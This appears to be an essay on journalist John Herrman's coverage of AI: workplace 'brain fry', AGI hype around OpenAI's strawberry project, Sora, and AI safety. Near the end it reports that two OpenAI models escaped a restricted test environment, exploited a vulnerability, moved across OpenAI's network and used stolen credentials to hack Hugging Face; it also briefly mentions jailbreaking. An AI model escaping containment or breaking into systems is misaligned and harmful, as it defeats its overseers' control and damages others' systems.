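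These findings all rest on workers' self-reports in one survey. People with chaotic jobs may pick up more tools, so the chaos could be causing the fatigue instead of the tools. Most AI users in the sample hadn't experienced brain fry, and Herrman noted on the program that not everyone who starts using a new AI tool gets it.

The researchers also found that when workers used AI to replace routine or repetitive tasks, their burnout scores were lower, though their mental fatigue was not (Bedard and colleagues). The Algorithmic Bridge's *How to Stop AI Agents From Frying Your Brain* reports a 15% difference in burnout and explains that burnout is a form of emotional exhaustion, while brain fry is a strain on attention and memory that can set in within minutes. The same software can therefore relieve burnout and cause brain fry. The NPR host, Brittany Luse, raised the burnout finding with Herrman,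 but he spent most of the interview on the harms.

Herrman described workers as "spamming" themselves by starting several tools at once, then having to work out whether any of the output is relevant to their jobs. A friend at an AI startup told him that all work comes down to whether you did something well or messed it up, and that AI assistants massively enlarge the "something." Herrman admitted that this friend, who uses AI to write software for building AI tools, was about as exposed to AI as a person can be. But he thought this extreme case raised a question for ordinary offices, where someone may produce five times as much code or twice as many reports without making the company any better off.

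Luse asked whether AI was turning workers into bosses. Herrman said it was only a simulation of management and that "you're not actually getting promoted." A person who directs agents does some of what a manager does, dividing up a project, assigning the parts and checking the results. But an agent can't take responsibility for its work, so the worker is responsible for all the output, including the mistakes. The worker's own manager still sees an employee, who should now be producing more.

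He suspected that many people were mistaking a loss of skill for a gain. Directing agents feels like advancement at first, but the job may be shrinking into watching software and catching its errors. That work is stressful because it demands constant vigilance, and it brings little recognition: "You don't get credit for the work, you get credit for the mistakes." The survey supports part of this, since the workers most at risk were those using multiple tools or overseeing multiple agents. It didn't track who was promoted over time, so his claim about careers is still a prediction.

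Herrman put much of the blame on employers. He cited the researchers' finding that brain fry was more common where roles were poorly defined and AI policies vague, and where managers told people to figure it out while expecting more from them. "Everyone's going a little nuts and no one's going more nuts than managers," he said. But bad management doesn't fully explain the problem. Julie Bedard of BCG told Axios that her team did the study partly because they saw this happening to people known as high performers. Those at risk were often early adopters excited about the technology, and some of them would presumably overdo it under any manager.

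### Slack, surveillance and jobs

The research reminded Herrman of his earlier reporting on Slack, the office chat program. He had begun his career at small media companies that operated out of chat rooms, so he was used to the format when the Times moved from email to Slack. Many colleagues weren't, and they complained that younger staff chatted too much and were performing their work in front of everyone.

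Herrman expects AI tools to unsettle office customs much as workplace chat did. Employers adopted chat because it was faster than email, but he said it also wiped out decades of shared understanding about when people were working and how to address a superior. Every message felt urgent, and offices had to negotiate these customs again. With AI, a worker who has finished for the day can send one more prompt, or leave an agent running overnight and read its output in the morning. He said most large companies are not very good at helping employees protect the boundary between work and time off, and don't think doing so is in their interest.

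The Algorithmic Bridge is more hopeful and argues that brain fry is partly temporary, because people haven't yet developed good habits for managing several agents. The history of Slack is consistent with brain fry either fading or persisting. Offices adapted to Slack, but in Herrman's telling they did so largely by accepting the interruptions as part of the job.

He also expects more surveillance at work. He said that automation tends to bring tracking and higher expectations, and that office workers will be startled to be monitored in ways that people in many other jobs take for granted. He thought the brain fry research only hinted at this, but the researchers' article in Harvard Business Review gives examples. Some firms measure and reward their employees' use of tokens, the small units of text that an AI model processes. Meta uses the number of lines of code that AI generates as one measure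 of its engineers' performance.

These examples support his forecast, though here the companies are checking that employees use AI enough. This rewards employees for running more agents and producing more output, whether or not anyone needs it, and is likely to cause the condition the researchers described.

Luse's last question was how companies would train their future leaders if AI took over junior employees' work. Herrman didn't answer that directly, but talked about jobs more broadly. He thought one could make a fairly comforting case that higher productivity would eventually mean more work across the economy, as it usually has. Among individual companies, a fast-growing one can use AI to make more of what it sells, but many are old and stagnant and mainly want to cut costs. He expected those companies to lay people off, cite AI as the reason, and leave the remaining staff to use it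 to fill the gaps.

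## What does he say about AGI claims and the risks of AI?

Herrman is more interested in how companies benefit from promising AGI, and how that promise affects the people who believe it, than in whether AGI is coming. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual work, and several companies have promised to build it. He appears not to have published a forecast of when AGI will arrive, an estimate of how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe, or a plan for regulating AI.

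### The strawberry account

Herrman (2024) treated the subject most fully in a September column, *The AI-Obsessed Are Driving Themselves Mad*, about an anonymous X account that began promising AGI in early August. "Tonight, we evolve," the account posted, minutes after Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, shared a photo of some strawberries. The account used a strawberry emoji in its posts because "strawberry" was reportedly OpenAI's internal code name for a new "reasoning" technology.

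The account's predictions were so specific that AI influencers tried to work out who was behind it. Some wondered whether an unreleased OpenAI model was writing the posts to publicize itself. Then Altman replied to the account unprompted, which made an absurd story seem plausible to people ready to believe it. But the release dates it had "leaked" came and went. Reddit's singularity forum, named for the theoretical point at which AI improves itself beyond human control, banned any mention of the account. Marie Haynes, a search-optimization specialist who had believed it, admitted her mistake in a blog post but concluded that people weren't prepared for what was coming.

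A second mystery followed when someone calling herself Lily Ashwood joined enthusiasts' live voice discussions on X about the supposedly imminent release of GPT-5. Her answers were fluent, and she was cagey about certain subjects, so some listeners decided that she was GPT-5. They questioned her as they would a chatbot, analyzed the sound of her voice, and noticed that her name contained the letters of "Ilya," as in Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who had left the company. Ashwood described herself as a single mother from Massachusetts and released a video making fun of the speculation, which a few people took as further evidence that she was software.

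Even Pliny the Liberator was briefly unsure. This anonymous account had a large following for its skill at jailbreaking, or getting AI tools to ignore their makers' limits. Pliny found the episode psychologically taxing and held a debriefing with followers, some of whom were angry.

Intelligencer's online version, *The AI Guys Are Driving Themselves Mad*, defines AGI as having "humanlike abilities," while the print version defines it as having human or superhuman abilities. That is a large difference, and part of Herrman's complaint was that enthusiasts were waiting for something so vaguely defined.

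Herrman thought the long wait between major models had left a "speculative void," which people were filling with paranoia and a little fraud. While they waited for the industry to deliver the machines it had promised, ones that could pass for human, people were "tricking each other." He held OpenAI partly responsible. The company made broad claims that human-level AI was near but kept its real plans secret, while some of its employees became minor celebrities by posting hints. Herrman judged that the resulting anticipation had materially benefited the company at a time when investors were growing skeptical.

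That is his own assertion. Most of the rest of the column reports what other people believed. He explicitly set aside "the plausibility or inevitability of human-level autonomous intelligence," and wrote that whether OpenAI could deliver what it was hinting at was another matter. In the column, he mentioned Sutskever's clash with Altman over AI safety only to explain the clue in Ashwood's name, and he took no side in the dispute. In November 2023 Sutskever had joined other directors in firing Altman, who was back within days.

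He did take one kind of risk seriously. He wrote that products that talk like people might exploit their users' willingness to treat them as people, and could trigger latent mental illness. As precedents, he cited the distress caused by even the first, very simple chatbots, and a Google engineer who became convinced in 2022 that an internal chatbot was showing signs of life. (Herrman wrote that the engineer quit in protest, but Google suspended and then fired him.) Pliny predicted that doctors would document the first case of AI-induced psychosis by December, and several followers replied that it had already happened to them.

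The worry was well founded, though anonymous replies on X are poor evidence for it. In 2025, doctors and journalists described enough cases of delusions growing during long conversations with chatbots that "AI psychosis" became a common informal name for the problem.

The column has aged less well as a guide to the technology. OpenAI released o1, the product of the strawberry project, on September 12, 2024, while the magazine issue containing the column was still on sale. The model worked through a problem in many intermediate steps before answering, and other leading developers soon adopted the method. Herrman was right that the anonymous account had known nothing, but the rumored technology was real and mattered a great deal, and the column gave readers little reason to expect that.

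### Sora and "normal technology"

A year later, Herrman wrote about a similar rise and fall in excitement, this time over a product people could use. OpenAI launched its video app Sora at the end of September 2025. Users typed a description and received a short video, which could include their own likeness or that of a friend who had agreed to it. The videos appeared in a feed much like TikTok's. In October, Herrman observed that users had gone from manic exploration to something like a hangover.

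OpenAI announced in March 2026, about six months after the launch, that it was closing the Sora app. The closure fits Herrman's account, but it doesn't prove that boredom was the cause. Generating video takes a great deal of computing power, and OpenAI had other uses for it. The closure is also weak evidence of how good the videos were, because an impressive AI model can still make a poor social network.

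Herrman has praised *AI as Normal Technology*, an April 2025 essay by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, as "sober." They argue that AI is comparable to electricity or the internet, and that its largest economic effects will take decades because organizations, laws and habits change more slowly than software. They reject the idea that AI is becoming a superintelligent species, and expect people to keep control of it through ordinary means such as auditing and monitoring. They would therefore rather make society resilient to accidents and misuse than restrict who can build powerful models.

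This probably appealed to Herrman because he usually explains a new technology by looking at the institutions that adopt it. In calling the essay "sober", he praised its manner but didn't commit himself to its forecast. Some of his own reporting is hard to reconcile with slow change. Students and job applicants took up chatbots within two or three years, and by his account this was already wrecking the college essay and the résumé. Narayanan and Kapoor could rightly reply that cheating on an essay is far from transforming an economy, but schools and employers have not had decades to adjust.

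Herrman shares the essay's objection to treating AI as a creature. In his April 2026 interview about brain fry, he told It's Been a Minute that people constantly make AI into a character, which makes conversations about it harder to untangle. For instance, calling a program an "agent" suggests that the worker who runs it has become a manager. The people who interrogated Lily Ashwood made the reverse mistake, taking a real person for an AI character because they had heard so much about such characters.

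### Who benefits from the predictions

Herrman's approach is based on the fact that predictions about AI also help to sell it. A company that needs enormous sums for computing has to persuade investors that its future products will be worth far more than its current ones. A forecast of AGI serves this purpose very well, and nobody can check it until later. A journalist who merely repeats such forecasts gives the company free publicity. The people making them know more than anyone else about the unreleased models, but they also have the most to gain if others believe them.

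Herrman is also suspicious of more modest claims. In May 2025, he wrote on Bluesky that it was "a massive favor to tech companies to talk about utility" when they were really trying to lock people in and keep them engaged, as they always had. He was applying to AI what he had learned from a decade of covering Facebook. The post goes too far if it means that usefulness doesn't matter, since a programmer who pays for a coding agent presumably wants the code it writes.

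The political scientist Henry Farrell, whose work Herrman recommends, and the statistician Cosma Shalizi make a related objection to sweeping visions of how AI will transform society. In *AI as Social Technology* (2026), they describe writers on AGI who treat it less as a technology than as a philosopher's stone that will purify human institutions. Farrell and Shalizi borrow the image from the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, who meant it as praise. According to Herrman's strawberry column, Andreessen had also given Pliny a grant in bitcoin.

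A company that calls its product dangerous also implies that it is powerful, so warnings can serve its interests just as promises can. In 2026, some critics accused AI companies of spreading fear to impress investors before going public, or to attract engineers who share those fears. Anthropic faced this suspicion that spring when it withheld its Mythos model from general release and shared it with a small group of companies so they could find flaws in their own security.

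That case also shows the limits of judging a warning by its motive. The research group Epoch AI combines about 40 tests into an index of what models can do, and Mythos produced the largest jump on it in three years. Anthropic may well have enjoyed the publicity, but the model was as capable as the company had suggested. A commercial motive also doesn't explain every warning. In September 2026 an Anthropic researcher quit over fears about AI safety, and dozens of politicians in the United States and elsewhere called for new rules, as Thompson (2026) recounts in *AI Safety Is Having a Moment*. The researcher's resignation did not obviously help Anthropic sell anything.

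### What attention to hype can miss

Herrman concentrates on the sales pitch for AI. The main weakness of this approach is that he may describe the pitch accurately and still leave readers unprepared for the product, because a claim can be hype and also be true.

The Strawberry project is the clearest example. OpenAI reported that o1 solved an average of 74% of the problems on the AIME, a qualifying exam for the American mathematics olympiad. GPT-4o, which the company had released only that May, solved 12%.

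Herrman left the question of AI's capability open and didn't take the hoax as a sign that nothing was coming. Anyone who did would have been badly surprised. But a writer who avoids predictions still affects what readers expect, and his columns gave them more reasons to doubt the industry than to prepare for its success.

Gains like this do less to weaken the essay Herrman called sober. Narayanan and Kapoor argued in it that the economy would absorb the models slowly, not that the models would stop improving. Exam problems also have one right answer, unlike much of the office work Herrman writes about.

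The idea of AI that improves itself has also moved closer to the mainstream. In the strawberry column, it was part of the background to a hoax. By September 2026, Thompson was often talking with people who work on AI about how soon "recursive self-improvement," in which powerful models build still more powerful ones, might arrive.

Anyone whose employer sells AI may gain from that belief, so Herrman's usual question about who benefits still applies. But readers also need to know whether the belief is true, and they can't determine that from who benefits.

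### His tone in 2026

Herrman sounded more impressed by the technology in 2026, but no less wary of the people selling it. On It's Been a Minute that April, he said some of what the newer models do is "kind of amazing to watch." He repeated an old joke that everything is AI until it works, and then it's just software, and thought many tasks were now making that shift. He had asked in 2024 whether the products would ever match the promises, and now worried that bosses were too quick to assume the tools always worked, leaving employees to make up for the failures.

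He also came closer to the subject of AI safety after OpenAI revealed in July 2026 that two of its models, one of them unreleased, had escaped from a restricted test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. According to Fortune (2026), the test environment had no direct internet access, so the models exploited an unknown vulnerability, worked their way across OpenAI's network to get online, and used stolen credentials in the attack. They also left a long record of what they were doing. Thompson notes that the agents exchanged tens of thousands of messages and often wrote out their reasoning.

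Herrman wrote a column about the Hugging Face hack, in which an unreleased OpenAI model really was loose on the internet. Two years earlier, he had described people who imagined they had encountered such a model but were actually talking to a woman in Massachusetts. The hack also tests his advice not to treat AI as a character. It is sensible to doubt that the models wanted to escape as a prisoner would, but Hugging Face had to deal with the break-in either way.
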